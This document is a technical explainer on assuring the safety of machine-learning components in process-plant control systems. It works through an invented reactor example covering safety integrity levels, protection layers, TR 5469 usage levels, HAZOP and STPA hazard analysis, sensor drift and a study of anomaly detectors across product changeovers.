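# Assuring the Safety of Machine-Learning Components in Industrial Control Systems

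## How a plant is controlled and where machine learning is used

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers, networks, software and operator screens that run a physical process, such as a refinery, a chemical plant, a power station or a water works. Engineers have traditionally written the control rules by hand and tuned them on the running plant. Many operators now add learned components, which are parts of the control system or of its advisory tools whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. A learned component might estimate a product's purity, warn that a pump is wearing out or suggest a cheaper way to run a distillation column. In a few plants, learned components also move valves.

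Safety engineers in these industries have an established way of arguing that a plant is safe enough, with numerical targets for how often each protective device may fail. Machine-learning components fit this approach rather poorly. A model's test score mostly reflects ordinary operation, because most of the data comes from it, whereas accidents tend to start in conditions that are rare in the data.

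### One control loop

The example reactor, which is invented, is a vessel in which a chemical reaction releases heat and cooling water in a surrounding jacket carries it away. It has 50 sensors for temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, which the control system reads once a minute. The operating limit is 120 °C. Reactions of this kind speed up as they get hotter, so if the cooling stops, the remaining heat makes the reaction release heat even faster. Engineers call this a runaway, and it can burst the vessel. In the example reactor, a runaway occurs 20 minutes after cooling is lost.

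In a simple control loop, a sensor, a controller and a valve keep a temperature steady. The controller compares the sensor's measurement with a set point, the value that the operators want, and calculates how far to open the valve. The valve lets in more or less cooling water, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures it again. NIST, the US standards institute, describes control loops this way in its 2023 guide to securing such systems. It uses the general term "actuator" for the valve, because a breaker, a switch or a motor can take its place. Loops can also be nested, with the temperature controller sending a set point to a second controller that adjusts the valve to maintain the coolant flow.

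Most process controllers use PID control (proportional-integral-derivative), which sets the valve from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the speed at which the error is changing:

u = K_p·e + K_i·∫e dt + K_d·(de/dt)

Here e is the gap between the set point and the measurement, u is the signal to the valve, and an engineer tunes the three constants. Engineers understand fairly well what each constant does because there are only three, whereas a learned controller may have thousands of parameters.

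A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs control loops and switching sequences close to the equipment. A distributed control system (DCS) links many local controllers on one site, such as a refinery, under common supervision. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does similar work over long distances, for pipelines, water networks and power grids, with a control centre that collects readings from remote sites every few seconds or minutes. The data historian is the database that stores the readings. Plants keep historians for reporting and troubleshooting. Historians are also the natural source of training data, so what a learned component first learns depends on what the historian recorded.

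### The layers of protection

Pumps fail and valves stick, so plants do not rely on the loop alone. The ordinary loops form the basic control system, which is the first layer. When a loop cannot hold the process, an alarm sounds and an operator can act, perhaps by starting a spare pump or cutting the feed. If that fails, or if there is no time for it, the safety instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and valves, brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. An automatic action of this kind is called a trip. The example reactor has a trip at 130 °C, ten degrees above the operating limit, and the trip shares no equipment with the temperature loop. The next layer is a relief device, a spring-loaded valve or bursting disc that opens under pressure without any electronics, and the last is the emergency plans.

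Adding layers of protection works well as long as they fail independently. If one event in ten gets past the operators and one in 200 gets past the trip, then one in 2,000 gets past both, unless a single fault defeats both. The first edition of IEC 61511, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for process plants, gives the example of checking whether the fouling that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors (IEC, 2003). If it could, the two layers together provide much less protection than their separate figures suggest.

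IEC requires designers to claim less than a tenfold reduction in risk from a basic control system, and to assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one every eleven years. The second edition of the standard, *Functional safety* (2016), expanded these rules. According to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017), designers who want to claim more than a tenfold reduction must now design and manage the control system to the standard. Otherwise, if a failure in the control system starts the hazardous event, they may count at most one protection layer within that system, and the layer must be separate from whatever failed. A backup controller on hot standby does not qualify, because one cause can disable both controllers.

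Most learned components are part of the basic control system or connected to it, so the same reasoning applies to them. For example, a fault detector might run on the same servers as the temperature loop and read the same thermometer. It then cannot count as a separate layer of protection against a failure of that thermometer, no matter how well it scores in tests.

### Demands, trips and safety integrity levels

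A demand is an event that requires a trip to act. For the example reactor, the demand is loss of cooling, which its engineers expect once every ten years. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that the trip fails when a demand occurs. The trip at 130 °C has a PFD of 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands.

In *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, the control-equipment maker Omron relates these numbers by the formula PFD = h / d, where d is the rate of demands and h is the remaining rate of hazardous events. For the reactor, h = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or one runaway in 2,000 years. This doesn't count any protection from the operators or the relief device. Designers usually start by choosing a tolerable h, then estimate d and calculate the PFD that the trip has to meet.

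IEC sorts the required reliability of protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. It uses two scales, depending on how the function operates. A trip that waits for a demand can be broken for months without consequence, so the measure is the probability that it is broken when the demand comes. Other functions act continuously, for instance by holding a flow that the process needs at every moment to stay safe. When a continuous function fails dangerously, the hazard follows with no further fault, so the measure is how often such failures occur per hour. Primatech notes that the second edition puts functions with up to one demand a year in low demand mode and those with more in high demand mode. PR electronics, which makes signal devices for safety systems, gives a single set of hourly bands for high-demand and continuous functions.

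| SIL | PFD (functions that act on demand) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (functions that act continuously) | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

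The reactor's trip falls in SIL 2. Process plants hardly ever use SIL 4 because it is too hard to achieve and maintain. Continuous safety functions are also rare in the process industries, according to IEC. A learned controller on the coolant valve would resemble one, though, because its failure could directly cause a loss of cooling. Because the trip is separate, the plant does not need to claim a SIL for the learned controller.

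A PFD is calculated from failure rates and test intervals. For a single device, ignoring repair time, it is roughly λ × T / 2, where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T is the time between proof tests, the periodic checks that reveal them. The formula divides by 2 because a hidden fault is present for half the interval on average before a test reveals it. *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the industry group The 61508 Association, works through a whole trip. Its shut-off valve assembly has 2.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours and is tested once a year, which gives a PFD of about 0.009. The design has two such valves, either of which is enough on its own. If they failed independently, the pair would have a PFD of about 0.0001. The Association calculates 0.00105, about ten times higher, mostly because it assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves together.

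The rest of that trip adds little to its probability of failure on demand. Three pressure transmitters, of which two must agree, contribute 0.00024 and the logic about 0.000002. The total is 0.0013, of which the valves account for four-fifths, and the risk reduction is 777. The 61508 Association then repeats the calculation with less favourable assumptions. With more common-cause failures among the sensors and input cards, the risk reduction drops to 717. When the proof tests are also assumed to miss some faults, as real ones do, it drops to 295. The valve test in the example includes no leak test, although leakage accounts for 15% of the valve failures in the data behind it. All three results are within SIL 2, but changing the assumptions alone reduced the calculated risk reduction by a factor of more than two and a half.

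This arithmetic covers random hardware failures, which come from wear and ageing. IEC separates them from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software and recur whenever the same conditions do. It holds that nobody can assign a statistical rate to systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The errors of a learned component are nearly all systematic. If a model gives a wrong reading for the reactor at 125 °C because its training data stopped at 118 °C, it will do so every time, and no handbook lists a λ for that error. A plant can therefore give a PFD for its valves with some confidence, but it has no comparable figure for the model.

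The SIL bands come from two standards. IEC 61508 covers all industries and matters most to makers of safety equipment, while IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. The current IEC 61511 series (IEC, 2026) still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on the third edition, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The scope of the new Part 1 includes a clarification on artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

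### How much time a trip has

The process safety time is the time between a failure and the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. For the example reactor, it is the 20 minutes from loss of cooling to runaway. Primatech points out that it depends only on the process, so faster electronics cannot lengthen it. The trip has to detect the failure and complete its action within this time, including any lag while the vessel responds. *Process Safety Time*, published by EEMUA, an association of equipment users, adds that this must hold under worst-case conditions.

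Engineers measure process safety time from different starting points. InstMC, the British measurement institute, counts from when the measurement reaches the trip point, because the time of the original failure may be impossible to determine. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining magazine, divides the interval into the time the upset takes to reach the trip point and the time then left for the trip to act. InstMC also questions the basis for the figure of one half in a common rule of thumb, that a trip should respond in less than half the process safety time.

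The choice of starting point can matter a good deal. Suppose the example reactor takes 12 minutes to reach its 130 °C trip point after losing cooling. Half of the full 20 minutes would allow the trip ten minutes to respond, but only eight remain once it starts. Counting from the trip point, the rule allows four minutes, which is safe. A learned warning might come well before 130 °C and give an operator more time to act. At one reading a minute, though, a model has at most 20 sets of readings from which to detect a problem, and the useful ones come early, when the temperatures have barely changed.

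### What learned components produce

For safety, it helps to sort learned components by their output, because the output determines what an error can do to the plant. In this respect, a neural network that estimates purity has more in common with a simple regression that estimates purity than with a neural network that moves a valve.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that the plant does not measure continuously. Refineries use soft sensors on distillation columns to estimate a product's composition between laboratory samples, based on continuously measured temperatures, pressures and flows. On the example reactor, a soft sensor could estimate how much unreacted material the vessel holds, and so how much heat a runaway could still release. An error in the estimate does no harm until a person or a controller uses the estimate. If the temperature loop takes it as an input, the error can affect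 the valve within a minute.

A fault detector uses a model of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when readings depart from it, for example when the reactor's coolant flow is too low for the position of its valve. Predictive maintenance does the same over weeks to detect wear. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners abroad, includes among its uses models that read DCS or SCADA data and alert operators to early signs of equipment trouble. A detector can miss a fault, or it can raise so many false alarms that operators stop checking them.

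An optimiser typically recommends operating conditions that would save energy or raise output. Chemical Processing reports that models at Evonik Oxeno's sites in Marl and Antwerp recommend plant settings, which operators review before adjusting anything. Language models can also give advice in the control room, though CISA says they are typically used in higher-level business systems that work on data exported from the plant. The safety of a recommendation depends on how well the operator reviews it, which depends on whether the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree.

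A learned controller produces an action, either moving a valve directly or sending set points to an ordinary PID loop. ENEOS Materials in Japan runs a distillation column with one, and Saudi Aramco uses several at its Fadhili gas plant. On the example reactor, a learned controller would set the coolant flow, perhaps to save water or to hold a steadier temperature than the PID loop can. It would not change the trip's PFD, since the two share no equipment, but it could change the number of demands on the trip. If the learned controller caused one extra loss of cooling every ten years, demands would double to 0.2 a year and the expected rate of runaways would rise from one in 2,000 years to one in 1,000.

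Designers would train and test any of these components for the reactor largely on data from the historian. The historian records one row of 50 values every minute, or 525,600 rows a year. Over ten years it would record more than five million rows, and the single loss of cooling that the engineers expect in that time would fill at most 20 of them. A fault detector that missed all 20 and classified every other row correctly would have an accuracy of 99.9996%.

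## Deciding what the component is allowed to do

Whether a learned component is acceptable in a plant depends on what it is allowed to do. A detector that misses every loss of cooling is useless as a safeguard, but it does little direct harm if nobody relies on it. Engineers need to decide on the component's role before they collect evidence, because the role determines which errors matter.

### The same error in four roles

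Suppose the example reactor is at 115 °C and a model estimates its temperature at 105 °C.

If the model only gives advice, it recommends less cooling and an operator decides whether to reduce it. The operator can compare the model's estimate with the thermometer reading on the screen and will probably reject the recommendation. The plant needs evidence that the model is accurate enough to be worth consulting and that operators make the comparison even when they are busy.

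A component that changes settings within limits sends a set point to the ordinary temperature loop. If the engineers allow set points only between 100 and 115 °C, the error can raise the set point no higher than 115 °C. The PID controller, using its own thermometer, then holds the reactor at that temperature, five degrees below the operating limit. Engineers can get much of the evidence by testing the limits. They can run the reactor at both ends of the range, and move the set point between them as fast as the limits allow, without knowing how the model works.

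If the model controls the coolant valve directly, the error partly closes the valve and the reactor heats up. The model has replaced the PID loop that could have corrected the error. Unless an operator steps in, the temperature reaches 130 °C and the trip has to act. The plant needs an estimate of how often this would happen.

In a protective function, the model's estimate would replace the trip's thermometer, and the trip would not act until the true temperature reached 140 °C, which may be too late. The error could stay hidden for years, until cooling failed. The evidence would have to show that the model works in a condition the historian has hardly recorded, and that it fails no more than about once in 200 demands.

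A component that only advises operators can become part of a plant's protection, with no change to its software, if the plant relies on operators acting on its warnings. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, counts the operator as part of the safety-related system wherever a safety function needs the operator to act. It typically assumes that operators fail to take the correct action one time in ten. If the reactor's fault detector catches 90% of cooling losses and operators respond correctly to 90% of its warnings, 81% of losses get the right response and 19% do not, so the risk falls by a factor of only about five. With exceptional care over alarms and training, HSE accepts an operator failure rate of one in 100, but the factor would still be only about nine because the detector misses 10% of losses.

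### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, gives an example of a scheme for classifying such roles. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged. TR 5469 is guidance, and ISO/IEC TS 22440, on the same subject, is still a draft. The scheme classifies AI on two axes. The usage level describes where the AI is in relation to the safety function, and the technology class describes how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires.

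| Usage level | Definition in TR 5469 | Possible case on the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where automated decisions by the AI are possible | A model that decides when to trip |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that checks the trip's sensors and reports faults |
| B1 | Used only in developing the safety-related system, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the trip's logic |
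| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A tool that searches old records while engineers write the trip's specification |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller on the coolant valve |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A soft sensor that feeds only a monthly production report |

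Class I technology is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and tests that cover what the standards miss. For Class III, no known methods can do this. TR 5469 notes that one component can contain several classes. The C++ libraries beneath a neural network can be Class I, while the deep-learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III.

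At every level from A1 to C, the scheme has no accepted route for Class III technology and assumes that training finishes before the component goes into service. Level D is the only level where any class of technology can follow existing standards and where a model may continue to learn while it runs.

The reactor's soft sensor, which estimates unreacted material, moves from Level D to Level C once an operator uses it to set the feed rate or the temperature loop takes it as an input. A simple regression based on well-understood chemistry might qualify as Class I because, according to TR 5469, safety is easier to demonstrate when a known scientific relationship links inputs to outputs. TR 5469 reserves Level C for extra risk reduction whose failure is not critical, so the fault detector is at Level C if the plant's risk calculation does not depend on its warnings. If the calculation does depend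 on them, Level A2 fits better. The detector is a neural network, so it would probably be Class II if engineers can specify which faults it must catch and test for them.

The learned controller is at Level C. It is in Class II if its designers can define and verify safe behaviour, and Class III if they can't. In that case, they could choose a simpler model, or move the controller to Level D by restricting it so tightly that it can no longer affect the trip. Running it on a separate server is not enough for Level D, because it can still affect the trip through the reactor.

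Level C is very broad. TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, so the level includes both a detector that halves that rate and a controller that multiplies it by five. Engineers still have to calculate how much a given component changes the rate.

### Extra demands on the trip

Without a learned controller, the reactor's expected rate of hazardous events is 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. Now suppose that a learned controller adds 0.4 demands a year, or one every two and a half years, to the existing 0.1. The trip's PFD stays the same, but the rate becomes

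(0.1 + 0.4) × 0.005 = 2.5 × 10⁻³ a year, or one in 400 years.

To get back to the original event rate, the plant would need a trip with a PFD of 0.001, at the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Even a perfect controller that prevented every loss of cooling would remove only 5 × 10⁻⁴ events a year, a quarter of what the faulty one adds, and a real one would remove fewer because no controller can stop a coolant pump from breaking. If the controller added more than 0.9 demands a year, the trip would no longer operate in low demand mode, and multiplying the demand rate by the PFD would be the wrong calculation.

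HSE expects designers to consider this effect even for control systems that have no safety function. If a control failure can raise the demand rate, the design analysis should include the control system's failure rates and modes, and the control system should be separate from the protective one. Plants should also consider the effect after start-up. *BPCS Requirements*, a user's extract from the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 on Scribd, includes a note that plants can review changes to basic control for their effect on the nature or frequency of demands. Retraining the reactor's controller would be such a change.

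Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and belongs to the ISA 84 committee that works on the standard, reports that most companies round IEC's minimum failure rate for basic control to 0.1 a year for every control loop. He considers the figure pessimistic, because it implies ten failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops. He still defends it, because a company that claims a better rate is in effect claiming a SIL 1 controller and has to design and maintain it as one. Plants also often change ordinary loops without a formal review, which makes human error more likely.

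Marszal's view that 0.1 failures per year is pessimistic is based on the record of conventional loops and their hardware. A learned controller has no comparable record. The limit is only the lowest failure rate that engineers may assume, so they would still need a reason to believe that the reactor's controller fails once in ten years rather than once in two and a half.

### Separating control from protection

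So far the controller and the trip have shared no equipment. Suppose instead that both use one thermometer, which fails unnoticed once in 100 years by sticking at a low reading. The controller reduces the cooling because the reactor appears cold. The true temperature rises past 130 °C, but the trip receives the same low reading and does nothing. The failure causes the demand and disables the trip at the same moment, so the PFD gives no protection:

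0.01 + (0.1 × 0.005) = 0.0105 a year, or about one in 95 years.

The shared thermometer adds 0.01 events a year, twenty times the original rate. Better valves or more frequent valve tests would hardly help, because they reduce only the second term. If the controller also causes 0.4 extra demands a year, the total is 0.0125 events a year, or one every 80 years.

IEC 61511 requires the safety instrumented system to be separate from basic control to the extent that its integrity is not compromised. Marszal points out that this qualification allows some sharing (a Kenexis podcast episode discusses the exceptions at length). According to the extract on Scribd, the two systems may not share a device whose failure could both cause a demand and disable the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. For the reactor's shared thermometer, that analysis would have to justify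 a twentyfold increase in risk.

A learned controller can come to depend on the protective system's sensors through its training data. The standard lets the protective system send operating information to the control system, so the trip's temperature readings may well end up in the historian. If the training data includes them, the controller can come to rely on the trip's thermometer even though it has its own. A fault in the trip's thermometer could then cause an upset that the trip cannot detect. Engineers therefore have to trace every input back to a physical sensor, including the inputs of any soft sensor that feeds the controller.

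Software needs separation too. Kenexis explains that anything in the safety instrumented system that can interfere with a protective function must meet the requirements for the highest SIL it can affect. If engineers installed the reactor's fault detector on the trip's logic unit and could not show that it would not interfere with the trip, the whole model would have to meet SIL 2. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) gives a practical reason to avoid this: plants change basic control far more often than protection. A controller on separate equipment can be retrained every month without any change to the trip. The paper describes designs ranging from "air-gapped", with no connection between the two systems, to "common", where both run in the same logic unit. Independence is hardest to demonstrate in a common design.

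The standard allows at most one protection layer within the basic control system, or two when something other than a control failure starts the event. If the reactor's learned controller cuts off the cooling, the plant can count either the fault detector's warning or an automatic feed cut-off in the same control system, but not both. If a pump fails, the plant can count both, provided they are independent enough. Marszal takes this to mean that they share only the processor and have separate sensors, input and output cards, and final devices such as valves. His calculations for Kenexis support a combined risk reduction of 100 for two such layers, but not 1,000 for three. Even for layers that claim a reduction of ten or less, UK inspectors, following HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, look for regular tests, control of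 changes and, wherever reasonably practicable, independence from the control system.

### Learned components inside a protective function

TR 5469 says AI in safety functions is worth examining because it might offer new ways to reduce risk. One is earlier detection. A model that detected a loss of cooling after four minutes would leave sixteen minutes before runaway, twice as long as the trip leaves.

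A model might also detect hazards that no single threshold can. Suppose the reaction stalls at 90 °C while the feed continues. Every reading is within its limits, but unreacted material builds up, and it could release its heat all at once when the reaction restarts. The trip at 130 °C may then come too late. A model that estimated the build-up could stop the feed much sooner.

One argument against relying on a machine-learning component for safety is that it is hard to verify. TR 5469 acknowledges that it is difficult to explain why a machine-learning function behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance. If the training data leaves out important cases, the model will be wrong about them, and adding more data from ordinary operation can make it perform worse in rare, critical conditions. Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid its use.

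Simpler protection often exists, and HSE prefers simple technology to complex. A low-flow switch on the coolant line would detect a loss of flow within seconds, sooner than any model that receives one reading a minute. For the stalled reaction, engineers could estimate the heat that the coolant removes:

Q = m·c·(T_out − T_in)

Here m is the coolant's flow rate, c is its heat capacity, and the bracketed term is its temperature rise. If Q stays well below the heat the feed should be producing, a fixed rule stops the feed. The rule must allow for heat stored in the vessel, but an engineer can check every term.

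That leaves hazards that are too complicated for a rule or that nobody has thought of. They are the best argument for a learned trip, but they are also the hardest to test, since you can't write a test for a hazard you haven't identified.

A plant can get much of the benefit by adding the model alongside the fixed trip, so that either can stop the reactor. As long as the model cannot block or delay the trip, the PFD of 0.005 still holds, and the plant need not claim any risk reduction for the model. The drawback is false shutdowns. Kenexis describes how operators of fired heaters, which are slow to restart, limit them. The control system first turns the flame down to a minimum, and the full trip follows only if the problem persists. On the reactor, the model could similarly stop the feed and open the coolant valve fully, leaving the shutdown to the trip. This seems a better first use than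 a learned trip, because a missed detection leaves the plant no worse protected than before.

### Choosing a role

| Proposed role | Usage level | Worst effect of an error | Evidence needed | Decision for the example reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | D | A wrong report | The output cannot reach a controller or influence operation | Allow |
| Advice with no claimed risk reduction | C | An operator makes a harmful change | Accuracy in the operating envelope; operators can check the advice | Allow for the soft sensor and fault detector |
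| Warning that the risk calculation relies on | A2 | A layer of protection is missing | Detection rate for the named hazard; operator response; independence; regular tests | Claim only the reduction shown, and never more than ten |
| Changing set points within limits | C | The set point stays at, or swings between, the worst permitted values | Tests at the limits; separate enforcement of the limits | Allow if the whole permitted range is safe |
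| Direct control of the coolant valve | C | More demands on the trip | A cautious estimate of added demands; no sensor shared with the trip | Allow only if (0.1 + added demands) × 0.005 meets the plant's target |
| Extra protective action alongside the fixed trip | C | Lost production | The model cannot block or delay the trip; false actions are tolerable | Allow, with no claimed risk reduction |
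| Sole protective function | A1 | No trip when cooling fails | Class I or II technology; evidence for the full PFD and SIL | Refuse while a simpler device can detect the hazard |

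## Finding how the component can fail in a physical plant

Once engineers have decided what a learned component may do, they have to work out how it could cause harm in that role. Process plants have used structured group reviews for this purpose since the 1970s. The same reviews work for a learned component if the team treats its output as another plant quantity that can go wrong. They are a better starting point than test data, which contains only the failures that the plant's data historian recorded.

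A review of the example reactor's learned controller could go as follows:

1. Write down the output, what uses it and in which operating modes. Here the output is a position for the coolant valve, once a minute.
2. Go through the ways the output can be wrong: none, late, stale, too high, too low, or right for a different operating mode.
3. For each action the controller can take, ask in which plant conditions the action would be unsafe, even if the controller works as designed.
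4. Trace each unsafe action back through the inputs to its physical causes.
5. Record what would detect the problem or limit the harm. If nothing would, change the design or give the component a smaller role.

### Guide words and unsafe control actions

The list of wrong outputs is adapted from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. According to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), HAZOP assumes that risky events are caused by deviations from the design or intended operation. A team from several disciplines combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little". For example, when the team applies "no" to coolant flow, it asks what could stop the flow, what would happen next and which safeguards would respond.

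The usual HAZOP guide words may not be enough for machine learning. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), most of them should carry over, but they are unproven in this use and might miss some deviations. Adding "stale" and "right for a different operating mode" would fill two likely gaps. A stale output comes from old inputs but arrives on time with a plausible value, so neither "no" nor "late" would prompt a team to consider it.

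The number of combinations of deviations grows quickly, a limitation that *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) describes. With six guide words, the controller's 50 inputs give 300 single deviations and 44,100 pairs of deviations on different inputs. A team can keep the analysis manageable by dividing the system into levels and studying each one separately, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis* proposes. For the reactor, the team could study the cooling loop as a whole, then the controller, and examine in detail only the inputs that can move the valve by a dangerous amount.

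The question about unsafe actions comes from systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed. STPA treats accidents as control problems, so an accident can happen even when no part has failed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to machine-learning systems and examines whether each control action could lead to a hazard if it is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or cut short. The answer depends on the state of the plant. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that an action becomes unsafe only in a particular context.

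| Guide word | What the learned controller does | When that is unsafe | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends no new valve position, so the valve stays where it is | The reaction is speeding up | Server or network failure |
| Late | Opens the valve five minutes after the temperature starts to rise | Cooling is failing and the reactor will reach its trip point in 12 minutes | Slow sensors, or heavy smoothing of their readings |
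| Stale | Keeps recalculating from a reading that has stopped updating | The true temperature is rising | Frozen input card |
| Too high | Opens the valve too far and cools the reactor to 90 °C | Feed continues, so unreacted material builds up | Thermometer that reads high |
| Too low | Closes the valve too far | The reactor is at full feed | Thermometer that reads low |
| Right for a different mode | Sets the flow that suits product A | The reactor is making product B, which releases more heat | Product label that nobody updated |

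Too much cooling can be dangerous even in a reactor whose main hazard is overheating. If the reaction stalls, the cold makes a later runaway worse. A team that considered only the temperature limit might miss this case, but would find it by asking when too much cooling is unsafe.

STPA can also find problems in which no single output is wrong. Suppose the reactor reaches 118 °C and the controller opens the valve fully. It then returns the valve to normal as soon as the reading falls to 110 °C. Each valve position is sensible for the temperature at that moment. But if the vessel still holds a lot of unreacted material, the controller has stopped the extra cooling too early and the temperature will rise again.

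The team then looks for scenarios that would lead to each unsafe action. STPA also covers cases where the controller's command is correct but the equipment does not carry it out. If the coolant valve is jammed, the controller can send the right position every minute while the reactor overheats, and testing only the model would not reveal the problem.

*RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for controllers that learn by trial and error against a numerical reward. The training data or the inputs often explain an unsafe command, so the team needs to know how the plant's equipment can distort both. This analysis takes a lot of expert time, so a plant might reserve it for components that can move valves or whose warnings the risk calculation relies on.

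### Sensors that stick or drift

A stuck sensor repeats one value. If the value is within the normal range, a range check passes it, and a model trained mostly on steady operation will also score it as normal. For example, a thermometer stuck at 110 °C gives the reactor's controller a normal reading, whatever the true temperature is.

Drift is harder to catch. Suppose the thermometer's reading drifts below the true temperature by a further 0.1 °C each week. The controller keeps the reading at 115 °C, so after a year the reactor is at about 120 °C, its operating limit, while the historian shows a flat line at 115 °C. If engineers train a soft sensor on that year's data, the relationship it learns between temperature and composition is wrong by up to five degrees. Testing it on more data from the same thermometer won't reveal the error, because the test data is wrong in the same way.

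### Fouling and ageing

Deposits gradually build up on the wall between the reactor and its cooling jacket, which engineers call fouling. The heat that the jacket removes is roughly

Q = U·A·(T_r − T_c)

Here A is the area of the wall, T_r is the reactor's temperature, T_c is the average temperature of the coolant, and U measures how easily heat passes through the wall. Fouling reduces U. If the reactor is at 110 °C and the coolant averages 40 °C, the difference is 70 degrees. After U has fallen by 20%, the difference must be 87.5 degrees to remove the same heat, so the coolant must average 22.5 °C. If the water arrives at 20 °C, this takes a very large flow. Once U has fallen by a little over 22%, no flow of this water can remove the same heat.

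A controller trained while the jacket was clean has learned how much cooling each valve position provides with a clean jacket. As the jacket fouls, the controller will open the valve too little when the temperature rises. This error is small at first and is largest when the reactor has the least spare cooling capacity.

Catalysts lose activity with use, and operators often raise the temperature to compensate. Suppose they run the reactor at 105 °C with a fresh catalyst and at 115 °C with an old one. A fault detector trained only on the first few months would raise false alarms later. A detector trained on the whole period would accept 115 °C at any time, including the week after a catalyst change, when a fresh catalyst makes the reaction release much more heat at that temperature. One remedy is to give the detector the catalyst's age as an input. Monitoring in service can catch such slow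 changes, but replacing a catalyst or cleaning a jacket changes the plant's behaviour within a day.

### Start-up, shutdown and changes of product

If the example reactor starts up twice a year and each start-up takes 12 hours, start-ups account for 1,440 of the year's 525,600 rows, or 0.27%. Engineers may remove those rows before training because the readings vary so much. Yet accidents are much more likely during start-ups. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites an analysis by the oil company Amoco of 15 years of its own operations, which found incidents ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal operation. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, puts the figure at five times.

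Relationships that hold in production can also reverse during start-up. The reactor's jacket is always colder than the reactor in production, but operators may run hot water through it during start-up to start the reaction. A model trained without start-up data may treat a correct start-up as a fault, or a faulty one as correct.

Product changes cause a different problem, because the same reading can be normal for one product and a sign of a fault for another. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark for three decades. They ran it in three modes, in which the plant made its two liquid products, G and H, in ratios of 50:50, 90:10 and 10:90. The data covered 52 variables, sampled every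 three minutes.

Islam and Carden's detectors were autoencoders, neural networks that compress a set of readings and then reconstruct it. Each compressed the 52 values into 32. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the set of readings and x̂ is the reconstruction. A network trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests a fault. Islam and Carden trained one pooled detector on all three modes and three product-specific detectors on one mode each. They set each alarm threshold so that 95% of normal readings would score below it.

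They then switched the simulated plant to another product without updating the detectors. In the worst case, a change from the balanced mode to the one that makes mostly H, the pooled detector flagged only two of nine runs. The product-specific detectors flagged every changeover. (The abstract gives the pooled detector's failure rate as 77.8% of the scenarios, which is the seven misses out of nine in this worst case.)

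The pooled detector missed the changeovers because it was trained to treat both products as normal. For the same reason, it could miss a real fault that made one product's readings resemble the other's. Suppose product A runs at 105 °C with the reactor's coolant valve 60% open, and product B runs at 115 °C with the valve 80% open. If a fault heats the reactor to 115 °C while it is making A, and the temperature loop opens the valve to 80% in response, the readings look like normal production of B.

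The experiment favours the product-specific detectors, though. Islam and Carden used a changeover as a stand-in for a fault or an attack, but a changeover is a legitimate operation. It moves the whole plant into a state that only the pooled detector had been trained on. On the simulator's 28 ordinary faults, the difference was much smaller, with an F1 score of 0.46 for the pooled detector and an average of 0.53 for the product-specific ones. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of faulty readings that raise an alarm, and a perfect detector scores 1. Neither score is good enough for operators to rely on. At the chosen threshold, about 5% of normal readings would raise an alarm, or 24 false alarms a day.

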